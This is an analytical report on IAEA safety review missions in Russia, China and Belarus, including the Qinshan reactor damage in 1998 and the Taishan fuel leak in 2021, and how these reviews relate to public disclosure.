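The IAEA has also reviewed Rostechnadzor, the Russian nuclear regulator, through an IRRS mission in 2009 and a follow-up in November 2013. Ramzi Jammal, a senior Canadian regulator, led the ten outside experts in 2013, who came from nine countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Ukraine. According to the IAEA (2013), he said that Rostechnadzor had become "an effective independent regulator".

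His team also found that Rostechnadzor's staff earned less than employees of the companies they supervised, which made it harder for the regulator to recruit and keep competent people. The team wanted Rostechnadzor to have dedicated funds to help regulators in countries that import Russian nuclear technology. Rostechnadzor promised to publish the final report.

The next mission took place thirteen years later, from late October to 6 November 2026. According to RusCable (2026), a Russian trade site, the 26 experts were led by Faizan Mansoor of Pakistan and included IAEA staff and people from 17 countries. They covered 11 subjects and planned visits to five working facilities. No American, British, French, German or Canadian regulator took part. Bulgaria was the only country from the 2013 team to send someone again.

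This team was even more varied than the ones at Beloyarsk and Novovoronezh. Japan, South Korea and Switzerland sent experts, and so did Hungary, which, like Bulgaria, belongs to the EU and NATO. But at least six of the 17 countries have Soviet or Russian reactors operating or under construction. Alexander Novak, a deputy prime minister, told the opening meeting that Russia was building plants in partner countries and helping them set up their own regulators. A good report on Rostechnadzor could therefore help Russia sell reactors.

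Argumenty i Fakty (2026), a Russian newspaper, reported that the team identified five good practices and made recommendations. At the closing press conference, Karine Herviou, the IAEA's head of nuclear safety, said by video link that Russia met the agency's standards "at a sufficiently high level". Prime (2026), a state-owned news agency, reported her remark under a headline that Russia ensured the safety of its nuclear facilities at a high level, and did not mention any recommendations. The mission had assessed how Russia regulates its facilities and had not certified that they were safe.

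### Zaporizhzhia

IAEA staff have also worked at Zaporizhzhia, the Ukrainian plant under Russian occupation, since September 2022. Russia and Ukraine both claim authority over the plant, so this is not an ordinary review by invitation. The staff stay for months at a time to watch for danger, not to grade the plant's management or collect good practices for other operators.

IAEA experts' access at the occupied plant depends on the occupying power. According to LB.ua (2026), a Ukrainian news site, they cannot move freely around the plant, and in 2025 the agency began rotating its staff through Russian-occupied territory. Ukraine has also accepted permanent IAEA teams at the plants it controls, with new experts arriving every three or four weeks. According to Energoatom, these teams check whether seven basic conditions for nuclear safety still hold.

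The IAEA's presence at Zaporizhzhia has had practical results that an ordinary review could not have had. Between late 2025 and June 2026 the agency brokered six local ceasefires. The last allowed crews to clear mines and repair a 750-kilovolt line that connects the plant to the grid, Eruygur (2026) reported for the Anadolu Agency, but the line could not go back into service because the substation at its other end was heavily damaged. In November 2026 Mikhail Ulyanov, Russia's envoy in Vienna, doubted that the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, would visit the plant that year, partly because Ukraine had not offered security guarantees, according to Vesti (2026).

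The same officials deal with both the reviews in Russia and the occupation of Zaporizhzhia, though the two are formally separate. At talks in Kaliningrad, the head of Rostechnadzor briefed the IAEA on his agency's supervision and licensing at Zaporizhzhia. He and Herviou also discussed preparations for the IRRS mission, according to Rostechnadzor. Rostechnadzor, which the IAEA praised in November 2026, was thus also claiming the right to license a plant that Russia had seized.

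### Credit for Rosatom

One objection to the wartime missions is that they lend Rosatom a respectability it can use abroad. Critics can point to Rosatom's publicity. After the Beloyarsk mission, TASS reported Rosatom's claim that the IAEA's experts had found the plant "close to ideal". Observers from Akkuyu, the plant that Rosatom is building in Turkey, had watched the mission. The praise came from the team leader, Simon Morgan, whom Rosatom Newsletter's *Fast reactors* quotes as saying that Beloyarsk was "very close to the ideal vision of the safest power plant". The IAEA's own release was more restrained and listed the weaknesses.

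The operator at Novovoronezh announced that all the areas under review had "proved compliant with IAEA standards", according to AtomMedia's *IAEA experts reviewed the operational safety of Units 4 and 6*. This reading was defensible because the team had made only suggestions. But the IAEA warns in its OSART releases that a mission is neither a design review nor a substitute for a full assessment of a plant's safety. A foreign customer who sees only the operator's headline will miss this warning.

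Hryhoriy Plachkov, a former head of the Ukrainian nuclear regulator, opposed a new IAEA mission to Ukrainian substations in October 2026. He told LB.ua that an "enclave of Russians" worked at the agency and might pass sensitive details to the Russian military. LB.ua counted 44 Russian and 12 Ukrainian citizens in the IAEA's secretariat in the summer of 2025. Plachkov also claimed that strikes had followed some earlier visits within hours. That is not evidence of a leak from the IAEA, since Russia already knew where the substations were and was attacking them. His stronger objection is that the visits did not stop the attacks.

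The case for continuing the reviews in Russia is that an accident there would harm people who had no part in the war, including people in neighbouring countries. WANO's board used similar reasoning in 2022 when it resolved that no member's plant should become isolated. Ending the missions would have removed the only foreign reviews of Russian plants whose results the public can read, including the findings on accident planning at Beloyarsk and on maintenance at Novovoronezh, without shutting any reactors. The IAEA also needs Russian cooperation to keep its staff at Zaporizhzhia and to negotiate ceasefires there. Grossi said of the June repair that "concrete progress remains possible, even during a large-scale war".

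This is a convincing argument for sending reviewers, but a much weaker one for the press conferences and flattering quotations, because the IAEA could give Russian engineers the same advice without the publicity. The loss of Western experts also makes the trade-off worse than it was in 2021. Russian plants now get advice from a narrower group of reviewers, many from countries that depend on Rosatom, while Rosatom can still advertise an IAEA review and list Britain and France among the participating countries.

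## China's first nuclear plants

Chinese experts joined both of the IAEA's wartime plant missions in Russia, and China has hosted missions of its own since 1989. When the first team arrived, mainland China had two nuclear power plants under construction and none in operation. Qinshan, on the east coast, was a Chinese design. Daya Bay, in the south, had French reactors and stood about 50 kilometres from the centre of Hong Kong, then under British rule. IAEA teams reviewed both plants, but the government faced mass opposition from nearby residents only at Daya Bay.

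### Why China asked so early

China joined the IAEA in January 1984 and set up a regulator, the National Nuclear Safety Administration (NNSA), the same year. Its nuclear industry had mainly served the military until the late 1970s, so its engineers knew reactors but had never run a commercial power station. Zhou, a vice minister of nuclear industry, wrote in the IAEA's magazine in 1987 that the government's policy was basic self-reliance with help from abroad (*Nuclear power development in China*). He wanted foreign equipment, finance and operating experience, and expected China to gradually become able to make its own nuclear equipment. An IAEA mission fitted this policy because it brought roughly a dozen experienced people to the site at little cost.

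The regulator, NNSA, also needed help. It issued its first codes on the design and operation of nuclear plants in 1986, when Qinshan was already under construction, and based its design rules on the IAEA's standards. According to the Chinese government's *The National Report under the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1998), Qinshan's designers had referred to foreign standards, and a safety review under the new Chinese rules followed later. NNSA was therefore judging the plant against rules written after it was designed, and it made sense to ask the IAEA for a second opinion because its standards were the basis for those rules.

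By 1987 China had asked the IAEA for a Pre-OSART mission at Qinshan. A Chinese expert had already served on a Pre-OSART team in Finland, so China knew something of the method. Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, told Hong Kong legislators that Vice Premier Li Peng wanted more nuclear plants and knew that opponents would exploit any incident at the first two. Blix had reason to speak well of a new member, but the motive he described is believable, because a government planning a large programme gains from finding faults in its first plant early, even if it also hopes for praise.

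### Qinshan

Qinshan's single reactor produces 300 megawatts and, like a VVER, uses pressurized water. About 70% of its equipment came from Chinese factories, according to *Qinshan*, an article in the American magazine Nuclear News. Many of the parts most important to safety were imported. *Study on Chinese Safety Infrastructure*, written while the plant was under construction, lists the reactor vessel, the main pumps and the instruments inside the core among the items China was buying abroad. The study says the claim that China was building Qinshan from "domestic resources" was largely "for the benefit of the Chinese public". It calls the imports encouraging because these parts required strict quality control.

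The Pre-OSART team came to Qinshan in 1989, two years before the plant produced electricity, so it could judge the construction and preparations but not how staff ran a working reactor. CCTV (2008), the Chinese state broadcaster, reported that 11 IAEA experts had spent three months on "careful testing" and concluded that the plant was "safe and of good quality", which "allayed many fears". Parts of this are hard to believe, and the story is better evidence of how the government used the mission than of what the team found. Missions last about three weeks, so CCTV may have counted the preparation and the drafting of the report. OSART reviewers also do not test equipment themselves or certify a plant as safe.

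Some of the findings reached readers abroad because the Nuclear News article summarized them in English. Their effect on the plant is less clear. Builders had to correct defective early construction work at Qinshan, and the government then postponed an opening planned for mid-1990 because of safety concerns. The IAEA team may have influenced that decision, but the plant was already behind schedule, since Zhou had expected it to start in 1989.

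Qinshan first supplied the grid in December 1991 and began commercial operation in April 1994. By June 1998, according to the Chinese government, OSART teams had reviewed both Qinshan and Daya Bay "before and after" they started operating. China had thus let foreigners see every operating nuclear plant on the mainland, which neither the Soviet Union nor Russia had done with its own plants.

### Daya Bay and Hong Kong

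Daya Bay was a commercial venture with foreign partners from the start. A Chinese state company owned 75% of it and a Hong Kong company 25%, according to *Environmental Performance of Daya Bay* (1998), a paper of Hong Kong's Advisory Council on the Environment. The main contracts, signed in September 1986, made the French company Framatome responsible for the reactors, Britain's General Electric Company for the turbines and related plant, and the French utility EDF for technical services. Hong Kong was to buy 70% of the electricity, but its residents, who lived near the plant, had no vote on whether China should build it.

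Those contracts came five months after Chernobyl. That year a petition against the plant gathered a million signatures in Hong Kong, and the Chinese minister of nuclear industry, Jiang Xinxiong, rejected it, according to the South China Morning Post's *Daya bay born into controversy*. In August, Hong Kong's legislators sent three delegations, one to France and Austria, one to the United States and one to Japan, to find out how other countries handled nuclear safety. They published a report, and China's state news agency then invited members of the delegations to Beijing to discuss it.

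Chinese officials promised the visitors that they would "certainly" invite an IAEA Pre-OSART team to Daya Bay and would prepare a full emergency plan before the plant started up. The government had probably wanted some foreign advice there anyway, as it did at Qinshan. But it offered the Daya Bay review in response to specific public fears, which it could do without reconsidering the site. A construction fault stopped work on the plant for a time in 1987, which must have made an outside check look more valuable.

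China kept the first promise, and the IAEA reviewed the plant before and after startup. The Hong Kong Legislative Council's *Daya Bay Contingency Plan*, a background paper for a mock debate in 2021, still cites these reviews as reassurance. It says the agency conducted them "to ensure" that the plant would operate in strict compliance with international standards. This overstates the IAEA's power, since its teams cannot make an operator comply.

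Hong Kong also got advice from the IAEA on its own emergency plan. Two IAEA experts travelled there after a mission at Daya Bay and found the plan "quite comprehensive", according to *Report of Mission to Hong Kong to Assist in Preparation for Exercise*. They wanted the government to define its levels of response more clearly and to change the measures it had planned for the Mirs Bay area. In *End Of Mission Report*, Jamison (1993) credited Hong Kong with an "aggressive program" of preparation. The advice was useful, but it covered what Hong Kong should do after an accident, and the petitioners had wanted to know whether Daya Bay was likely to have one.

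IAEA observers who watched an emergency exercise in Hong Kong in May 1993 thought serious radiological consequences for the territory were extremely unlikely. According to a letter in the South China Morning Post's *Daya issue*, evidently from a Hong Kong official, they also confirmed that a Chernobyl-type accident was impossible at Daya Bay and that its containment would limit the effects even of a melted core, and the government reported their comments to legislators that July. The comparison with Chernobyl was fair, since the French design has a containment and does not use graphite. But these points about the reactor's design gave residents no information about how well its new operators were trained or how many faults the reviewers had found.

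After Daya Bay's first reactor started in 1993, Hong Kong officials refused legislators' request for details of their talks with China on emergency plans, according to the South China Morning Post's *Legco in dark over Daya Bay*. Li Peng, by then premier, opened the plant while Hong Kong's emergency plan was still incomplete. Senior police officers told the newspaper that they still needed agreements with mainland officials and would keep their "fingers crossed" until then (*Daya Bay safety plan incomplete*). The nearest part of Hong Kong, the Sai Kung peninsula, was 20 kilometres from the reactors. China had admitted visiting experts more readily than it agreed with Hong Kong on who would warn whom in an emergency. The two sides set up an official notification channel in the mid-1990s.

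### What broke at Qinshan in 1998

In June 1998 the Chinese government assured other countries that Qinshan and Daya Bay were safe to keep running, citing years of operation, inspections, tests and NNSA's own reviews. The statement appeared in China's first report under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, a treaty whose members review one another's reports. Within weeks, Qinshan's operator found serious damage inside the reactor.

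There had been a warning sign during the previous fuel cycle, when staff had trouble inserting some of the thin tubes that carry measuring instruments into the core from below, according to Nuclear Engineering International. These tubes pass through 33 steel columns under the structure that holds the fuel. When the plant shut down for refuelling, the operator sent in a camera and found 23 of the columns damaged, some beyond use. The force of the cooling water in normal operation had broken them, and loose parts had then knocked about at the bottom of the reactor vessel and damaged its lining. Nuclear Engineering International dates the discovery to July 1998, while the government put it in August.

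The repair kept the plant closed for most of a year. In September the operator hired the engineering company ABB to inspect the damage, and in December it hired the American company Westinghouse to repair it, according to the Chinese government's *The National Report under the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2001). Westinghouse lifted the whole structure, which weighed about 64 tonnes with its bracing, out of the vessel and turned it upside down so that workers could reach the broken parts. Nobody had done this before. The company replaced all 33 columns with stronger ones and fitted larger bolts. It left the damaged lining in place after engineers judged that the vessel could run safely with it. The repaired structure went back into the reactor on 25 June 1999.

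The public heard about the damage only after this work. On 4 July 1999 Japanese newspapers were alarmed that China had waited a year to reveal it, according to *Alarm at delay in reactor report* (1999), a press clipping on the India Environment Portal. The Asahi Shimbun wrote that the case showed problems with "technical standards and disclosure of information". *China closed nuclear plant quietly in '98* (1999), a clipping on the same site from two days later, reports that Chinese officials confirmed the plant had quietly shut down a year earlier because of structural flaws.

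People in the nuclear industry had known much sooner. From September 1998, ABB had the job of inspecting the damage, and in October the operator asked foreign experts how best to repair it. The operator then invited companies to bid for the work, so the bidders must have known at least roughly what had broken. Qinshan's managers were willing to show foreigners a serious fault when they needed help with it. By then they had worked with IAEA reviewers for almost a decade, which may have made it easier to ask, but it had not made them or the government any quicker to inform the public.

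The IAEA teams cannot fairly be blamed for missing the damage. OSART missions do not review a reactor's design, and this was a design fault hidden under the core, where only a camera could find it. The programme's rules cover only the mission's own report, so they do not require later faults to be announced. The plant stayed shut during the repair, so the delay did not leave people living beside a dangerous reactor. The government later reported that neither of its plants had released excessive radiation since first loading fuel. The case does show that a host can open its plant to reviewers and still be slow to disclose bad news.

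In its second report under the convention, in September 2001, the government attributed Qinshan's very low output in 1998 and 1999 to the damage. It said the reactor had run for 11 months without interruption after the repair. It also described a full periodic safety review, a five-year programme of technical and managerial improvements, and more training, especially for senior managers.

On 23 May 2010, staff at Daya Bay noticed slightly higher radioactivity in the cooling water of unit 2. The media disclosed this on 14 June, and the next day CLP, the Hong Kong power company that is a shareholder in the plant, called it "a minor operational incident", according to the Hong Kong government's *LCQ1*, a reply to a legislator. The delay was about three weeks, compared with almost a year at Qinshan, although the event was far less serious. The comparison proves little, because the two cases are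 12 years apart and differ in other ways. But Daya Bay had a shareholder that answered to the Hong Kong public, and journalists and legislators there had been asking questions since 1986. This scrutiny seems a likelier reason for the quicker disclosure than the IAEA's missions, which both plants had hosted.

### Later missions and a much larger fleet

As China built new plants, it kept inviting the IAEA. A Pre-OSART team spent two and a half weeks at Tianwan, a plant with Russian-designed reactors, in January and February 2004. According to the IAEA's summary, the team reviewed nine areas, including training, maintenance, emergency planning and reactor start-up, as well as safety culture.

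Between 2017 and 2019 the IAEA sent a full OSART mission to the Qinshan company's Fangjiashan plant, with experts from Belgium, Brazil, France, Germany, Norway, Russia, Slovakia and other countries. The plant's two reactors use a Chinese design developed from a French one, so the plant combines the two approaches that China had tried separately in the 1980s.

Foreign reviewers also returned to the old reactor at Qinshan. Its operator wanted to run it for 20 years beyond its original 30-year life, which ended in 2021, and asked the IAEA to check how it was managing old equipment. A team came in June 2017, and a follow-up team spent four days there in May 2019, according to the agency's summary of both visits. By the end of the follow-up, the operator had applied to NNSA for the extension, the IAEA (2019) announced. The review could help the operator prepare its case, but NNSA would decide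 whether to grant the extension.

NNSA had received recommendations from an IAEA team by 2001, and it hosted an IRRS mission in July 2010 and a follow-up in 2016. The report on the 2010 mission, *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Mission to People's Republic of China* (2010), is public and in English. The most recent team had 20 regulators from 17 countries, including the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Russia, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *IAEA reviews China's nuclear safety framework*. Unlike Russia, China therefore still has reviewers from a mix of countries. Reviewers from countries that compete with China for reactor sales have little reason to flatter NNSA.

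China's invitations to OSART teams have not kept pace with its number of reactors. If teams reviewed both early plants before and after startup, China hosted at least four missions between 1989 and mid-1998, when it had three working reactors. The IAEA counted 13 missions by May 2022, the last in 2019, so at most nine took place in the 21 years after mid-1998. On those figures, both periods averaged about one mission every two and a half years. Meanwhile, the number of working reactors rose to 32 in 2016 and has since reached 59, with another 32 under construction.

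The pandemic probably explains part of the gap after 2019. In June 2025 a Pre-OSART team finished a 17-day mission at San'ao, a new plant, at the government's request. The IAEA (2025) announced that the team found the operator showed a commitment to safety. The company that operates Fangjiashan, where about 700 of its 4,000 employees work, also runs the old Qinshan reactor, so managers could apply the advice from Fangjiashan's mission at other plants too. But outsiders cannot check whether they did, and most Chinese reactors have started up without a prior IAEA visit.

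WANO's reviews may fill much of the gap. Chinese companies belong to all four of its regional centres, so the industry can draw on experience with several kinds of reactor, and no single group of foreign operators reviews the whole fleet. JNPC, the Chinese company on the governing board of WANO's Moscow Centre, runs Tianwan, so the centre suits the plant's Russian reactors. WANO also has an office in Shanghai. Wikipedia's *Nuclear power in China*, a weak source, states that each plant generally has one outside review a year, from the IAEA, WANO or a Chinese industry body. If that is right, the IAEA can account for only a small share of these reviews.

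The IAEA's results are easier for outsiders to obtain. Its *Report of the Operational Safety Review Team (Pre-OSART) Mission to Taishan* (2017) is public and in English, as are its summaries for Tianwan and Fangjiashan. Taishan is a plant in Guangdong with two large French-designed reactors, and the team worked there from 9 to 26 January 2017, before either reactor had started up. China let the agency publish this review of one of the country's most prominent projects. One of the reactors suffered fuel damage four years later.

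## Fuel damage at Taishan in 2021

The Taishan plant is 140 kilometres west of Hong Kong. Its two reactors were the first EPRs, a large French design, to enter commercial service. China General Nuclear (CGN), a state company, owns 51% of the joint venture that operates the plant, the French utility EDF owns 30%, and a utility from Guangdong province owns 19%. EDF's majority-owned subsidiary Framatome designed the reactors and supplied the fuel. When fuel in unit 1 began to leak, these roles allowed EDF and Framatome to follow the problem for months, which no visiting IAEA or WANO team could have done. In July 2021 EDF said publicly that it would have shut down a reactor in France with the same problem.

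### Why gas in the cooling water matters

An EPR's fuel rods are long, thin metal tubes filled with uranium pellets. The tube wall, called the cladding, is the first barrier that holds radioactive material in. The sealed cooling circuit is the second and the containment is the third. Unit 1's core has 241 bundles of 265 fuel rods each, or almost 64,000 rods, according to World Nuclear News' *CGN takes Taishan 1 offline following fuel failure*.

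When uranium atoms split, some of the fragments are krypton and xenon. These noble gases hardly react with other substances, so they easily escape into the cooling water through even a small hole in the cladding. Operators monitor the water continuously and can detect a leak quickly. They can also use the readings to estimate roughly how many rods are leaking, but they can get an exact count only after stopping the reactor and unloading the fuel.

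A few leaking rods pose little danger to people outside the plant while the other two barriers hold. Operators still limit the radioactivity of the cooling water, because a higher level would release more radioactive material if a pipe broke and gives maintenance workers a higher dose. A rising level can also mean that the holes in the rods are growing and that fuel particles may soon wash out.

Most operators have had some fuel leaks. World Nuclear News' *Fuel failure confirmed at Taishan 1*, citing IAEA figures, puts the industry's average in 2006 at about 14 leaks per million rods loaded. At that rate, a core the size of Taishan's would have about one.

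### From Framatome's request to the regulator's answer

Unit 1 started its second fuel cycle at the end of September 2020. EDF's *Universal Registration Document 2021* reports that unusual readings in the water then gradually raised suspicions that rods were leaking. CRIIRAD's *Request for clarification concerning the cladding rupture incident* (2021), a letter from a French radiation-monitoring group to the French regulator, says the problem was discovered in October 2020.

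In late May 2021 Framatome contacted the US Department of Energy, according to CNN's *US assessing reported leak at Chinese nuclear power facility*. It filed a formal request on 3 June and asked on 8 June for a faster decision. The US government had no authority over the plant, but CGN was on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricted it from buying American technology without a waiver, as Nuclear Engineering International explained. Framatome wanted help from American experts, according to The War Zone's *Global concerns and questions grow*, so it needed US permission to pass that help on to Taishan.

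Framatome's memo of 8 June called the situation "an imminent radiological threat to the site and to the public". According to CNN, the US government would grant the waiver on only two grounds, one of which was an "imminent radiological threat", so Framatome had a legal reason to use those words. Three days later it told journalists that the plant was "operating within the safety parameters".

Framatome wrote in the memo that the plant had to shut the reactor down if it exceeded a limit originally set in line with French practice. As more rods failed, the Chinese regulator, NNSA, had raised the limit to more than double its original value. By 30 May the reactor had reached 90% of the new limit, and Framatome suspected that the operator would ask for another increase. If these figures are right, the reactor was running at more than 1.8 times the original limit.

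The US National Security Council held several meetings about the plant in the week before CNN's report. Officials spoke to the French and Chinese governments and concluded that the reactor was not at a "crisis level". On 12 June the French regulator proposed technical talks to NNSA, according to ASN's *Taishan EPR* (2021). On 13 June the plant said that both reactors met all safety rules and that radiation readings in the surrounding area were normal.

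On 14 June, the day CNN published its story, EDF confirmed that noble gases had built up in unit 1's cooling circuit. DW's *Chinese nuclear plant is fixing 'issue'* (2021) quoted the company as saying, "We are not in a scenario of an accident with a melting core." S&P Global's *China's Taishan-1 reactor has five damaged fuel rods* (2021) reported that EDF was also seeking a meeting of the plant's owners.

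The Chinese government confirmed the damage on 16 June, in a post on a ministry's social media account. NNSA estimated that about five rods had damaged cladding, or less than 0.01% of the core, while the design allowed for 0.25%. It called such damage "a common phenomenon" and blamed "uncontrollable factors" such as manufacturing, transport and loading. But five rods was about five times what the industry's average would predict. NNSA briefed the regulators of other countries with EPRs that day. AP's *China says nuclear fuel rods damaged, no radiation leak* reported that the Hong Kong government was still asking officials in Guangdong for details.

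### The disputed limit and the shutdown

NNSA denied that it had raised the acceptable level of radiation outside the plant to keep the reactor running. It said that it had approved a revised limit on noble gases in the cooling water, and that this limit was unrelated to radiation measured outside the plant. "The concept described in the CNN report is wrong," it said, according to NucNet.

Framatome and NNSA may have been describing the same change. A limit on gas in the water helps to cap the dose that people outside could receive. Framatome's memo described the limit by that purpose, while NNSA described it by what it directly measures. In its denial, NNSA corrected CNN on the type of limit but did not answer Framatome's main complaint, that the regulator had relaxed a shutdown limit as the reactor's condition worsened. A regulator can have good technical reasons to do this, for instance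 if the first limit was needlessly cautious. World Nuclear News' account of the statement does not include such a reason, or the old and new values.

French authorities, by contrast, had tightened their limits after many fuel rods failed at the Cattenom 3 reactor, according to an IAEA publication quoted by a participant in the online forum discussion *Taishan nuclear reactor Xenon problem*. The new limit for French 1,300-megawatt reactors was 100 or 50 billion becquerels of noble gas per tonne of water, depending on the condition of the leaking fuel. A forum post is a weak source, and the EPR is a different and larger reactor, so these numbers do not show what limit France would have set at Taishan.

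The plant's board met on 22 July. EDF (2021) announced afterwards that the readings were still below Taishan's limits and that these limits were consistent with international practice. But it described the leaks as "evolving" and said that under its procedures in France it would have shut the reactor down to assess the problem and stop it from getting worse. Those procedures evidently called for action on a worsening trend even when the readings were below the limit that applied at Taishan.

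EDF would have lost money from a shutdown too. At the temporary price of 435 yuan per megawatt-hour given in EDF's registration document, the joint venture earned roughly 18 million yuan a day at full power. EDF's potential loss makes its advice more credible, although it also had the EPR's reputation to protect and was seeking a licence for another EPR at Flamanville, in Normandy.

On 30 July CGN announced that it would shut down unit 1 for maintenance after "lengthy conversations between French and Chinese technical personnel", according to NDTV's *China Nuclear Reactor Shut Down For "Maintenance", Says Operator* (2021). The announcement came eight days after the board meeting, so EDF's position probably influenced the decision. CGN described the shutdown as "conservative decision-making" and did not concede that it should have shut the reactor down sooner. CRIIRAD argued that the operator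 should have acted well before July to protect workers and residents.

### What the inspection found

The operator finished unloading the fuel on 22 August, with Framatome's experts taking part. Detailed claims about the damage became public in November through an anonymous whistleblower in the nuclear industry who had contacted CRIIRAD. The group's director, Bruno Chareyron, told The Diplomat (2021) that the person would probably lose their job if they spoke openly.

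CRIIRAD asked the French regulator, ASN, to confirm that about 70 rods in about 30 bundles had leaked. According to CRIIRAD, ASN replied on 15 December that it had no precise information. The unconfirmed figure of 70 rods would be 14 times NNSA's estimate, but only about 0.1% of the rods in the core. Even if it is correct, it does not prove that NNSA lied in June, because NNSA made its estimate without examining the fuel directly, and more rods could have failed during the six weeks the reactor kept running.

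The fullest public explanation came from IRSN, the institute that advised ASN. IRSN's *Retour d'expérience des projets d'EPR dans le monde* (2022) reports "numerous" leaking rods but gives no count. All were in bundles that had spent the first fuel cycle at the edge of the core. Small springs that held the rods in place near the bottom of these bundles had broken. EDF's registration document adds that the loose rods then wore through their cladding.

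Manufacturing had left the springs under stress, and stressed metal can corrode and crack in hot water. Neutrons normally relax the stress soon after the reactor starts. But in an EPR, the lowest springs sit below the first fuel pellets, where there are few neutrons, especially at the edge of the core. Unit 1 had also been slow to reach full power, so its springs received even fewer neutrons.

The same kind of spring had already broken in French reactors, where EDF had for some years been using bundles with springs heat-treated to relieve stress. The first fuel at Taishan apparently lacked this treatment. NNSA was therefore partly right to blame manufacturing, but the fault was hardly "uncontrollable", since the French industry knew how to reduce it. EDF replaced 64 bundles intended for Flamanville with treated ones.

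IRSN also described how uneven water flow at the bottom of the reactor vessel made the fuel bundles sway about once a second. This caused the power to fluctuate and wore parts of the bundles against the structure around the core. Tests on a one-fifth scale model had not predicted this. The whistleblower had described the movement correctly but blamed it for most of the leaks, whereas IRSN attributed them to the corroded springs. IRSN's *Que s'est-il passé à Flamanville et quels enseignements en a-t-on tirés* (2022), a presentation for a public debate on new French reactors, concluded that EDF must modify the water flow in Flamanville's vessel after its first fuel cycles.

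A third problem emerged later, when IRSN (2023) reported that cladding at "the first EPR put into service" (Taishan 1) had corroded faster than expected. EDF still regards Taishan as a warning. It plans to refill Flamanville's core with reinforced fuel after the reactor's first shutdown, in late 2026 or early 2027, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *EDF to restructure Flamanville 3 EPR core*.

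Much of this information became public because Flamanville did not yet have a licence. ASN had no authority in China, but its report for 2021 listed the broken cladding at Taishan among the matters to examine before the French reactor could start. EDF had to explain what had gone wrong at Taishan to show that it would not happen at Flamanville.

### Partners and visiting reviewers

Several organisations had some knowledge of unit 1 in the summer of 2021, but their access to information and their power to act on it differed greatly.

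| Party | What it could see | What it could do |
|---|---|---|
| The joint venture, with CGN as majority owner | The plant's own readings and records | Stop the reactor at any time |
| NNSA | The operator's reports and the site itself | Change the limits or order a shutdown |
| EDF | Data from the operator | Argue its case on the board and in public |
| Framatome | Enough data to track the reactor against its limit | Advise, and ask Washington for a waiver |
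| ASN | Briefings from NNSA | Demand answers from EDF about Flamanville |
| IAEA | Reports from China's atomic energy authority | Ask questions and pass on the answers |
| The public | Official statements and leaked documents | Put pressure on the governments and companies |

EDF's position was weaker than its 30% stake suggests. It had to rely on data "provided by the operator", and its phrase "according to the data available to EDF" suggests that it may not have had all of the data. It could ask for a meeting but could not stop the reactor. *EDF Says It Would Shut China Nuclear Reactor* (Dalton, 2021) reported that the decision was "beyond its control". Framatome, the supplier, had detailed information by the end of May but needed a waiver to use American help.

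A team like the one the IAEA sent to Taishan in 2017 can check whether a plant has sound procedures for leaking fuel and has trained its staff to follow them. It cannot predict the readings four years later, or whether the regulator will change the limit when they rise. WANO's teams have presumably visited too, but their reports would be confidential.

During the dispute, the IAEA mostly passed on what China had told it. IAEA (2021) cited the Chinese authority for its statements that the plant was in normal condition and had released no radiation, and did not mention any check of its own.

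An outsider would have needed the daily readings, the old and new limits, and the reasons for the change to judge whether the reactor should keep running. EDF and Framatome had at least some of this information, but they were not independent, because the reactor and its fuel were French. A visiting IAEA team would have been more neutral, but its visit would have been scheduled long in advance.

### Concealment or misreporting?

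People who think China hid the problem can point to the timing. Signs of leaking had appeared months before CNN published its story, and the plant's statement the day before the story acknowledged no fault. The government confirmed the damage only after CNN's report and EDF's announcement. Foreign companies knew about a serious problem before the Chinese public did, as they had at Qinshan in 1998.

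But China did not hide the fault from everyone. Framatome knew how close the reactor was to its limit, EDF received data, and NNSA agreed to talk to ASN within days of being asked. CNN also made the story more alarming than the evidence justified by putting the "imminent" threat in its opening sentence and explaining the phrase's legal significance only later. It also described NNSA as an agency for the military use of nuclear science, apparently confusing it with its American namesake. Nuclear News' *Taishan-1 EPR resumes operation a year after shutting down* (2022) compared the episode to a bad game of "telephone", in which a message changes as people pass it on.

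The evidence fits a minor radiological fault that the authorities disclosed late and incompletely. No published measurement shows that it harmed anyone outside the plant. The claim that the reactor stayed within its limits was less reassuring than it sounded, because NNSA had revised the limit for the gas in question. The claim that there had been no release is also doubtful if taken literally, because DW reported the French side as saying that gas emissions from the plant were within acceptable limits. This suggests that the operator was discharging some gas under control, which is normal practice and different from a leak.

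Unit 1 resumed operation on 15 August 2022, after more than a year offline. CGN told the stock exchange that monitoring results in and around the plant were normal but gave no further details, according to Macau Business' *China reconnects nuclear reactor after shutdown due to damage*. IRSN published its account of the broken springs two months later.

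## Belarus's Ostrovets plant and Lithuania's objections

Belarus's only nuclear power plant is near Ostrovets, close to the Lithuanian border. Vilnius, Lithuania's capital, is 50 kilometres away according to NucNet's *IAEA Completes Nuclear Security Advisory Mission* (2021), or 40 according to the Lithuanian government. Russia supplied the two VVER-1200 reactors. Prime reported that the first joined the grid in November 2020 and the second entered service in November 2023. Lithuania, which had closed its own plant at Ignalina under its agreement with the EU, opposed the project throughout.

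Belarus responded by inviting foreign reviewers, and the IAEA sent at least ten safety missions between 2008 and 2021. Lithuania accused Belarus of choosing reviews that could not address the main dispute over whether a plant should have been built there.

### Why Belarus invited so many missions

Belarus had never run a nuclear power plant, and its regulator, Gosatomnadzor, had never supervised one. The IAEA offers such countries an Integrated Nuclear Infrastructure Review (INIR), which checks 19 subjects, from laws to staffing. In 2012 the first INIR team gave Belarus 16 recommendations and 22 more specific ones, according to the IAEA. The reviews cost Belarus little. The agency's technical cooperation programme and other outside contributions paid for a second INIR mission in 2020, the IAEA (2020) reported.

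Lithuania's complaints gave Belarus another reason to seek an outside review. The Espoo Convention, a United Nations treaty, requires governments to assess how large projects could affect the environment in neighbouring countries and to consult those countries. In June 2014 the treaty's members decided that Belarus had broken it when construction began. They asked Belarus to seek an independent assessment from the IAEA, according to *Belarus Nuclear Plant In Non-Compliance With Espoo Convention* (Mitev, 2014).

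Belarus requested an IAEA mission on the site that autumn. Its deputy energy minister, Mikhail Mikhadyuk, later acknowledged the connection but stressed that "it is up to the country itself" whether to invite the agency, according to the government website Belarus.by.

| Date | IAEA mission | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Two site safety reviews | Ground conditions at three possible sites |
| 2012 | First INIR | Preparations for building a plant |
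| 3–14 October 2016 | IRRS | The regulator and the safety rules |
| 16–20 January 2017 | Site and External Events Design (SEED) | Protection against earthquakes, floods, aircraft crashes and other outside hazards |
| October 2018 | Emergency Preparedness Review | Plans for a nuclear or radiological emergency |
| 5–22 August 2019 | Pre-OSART | Preparations for running the plant |
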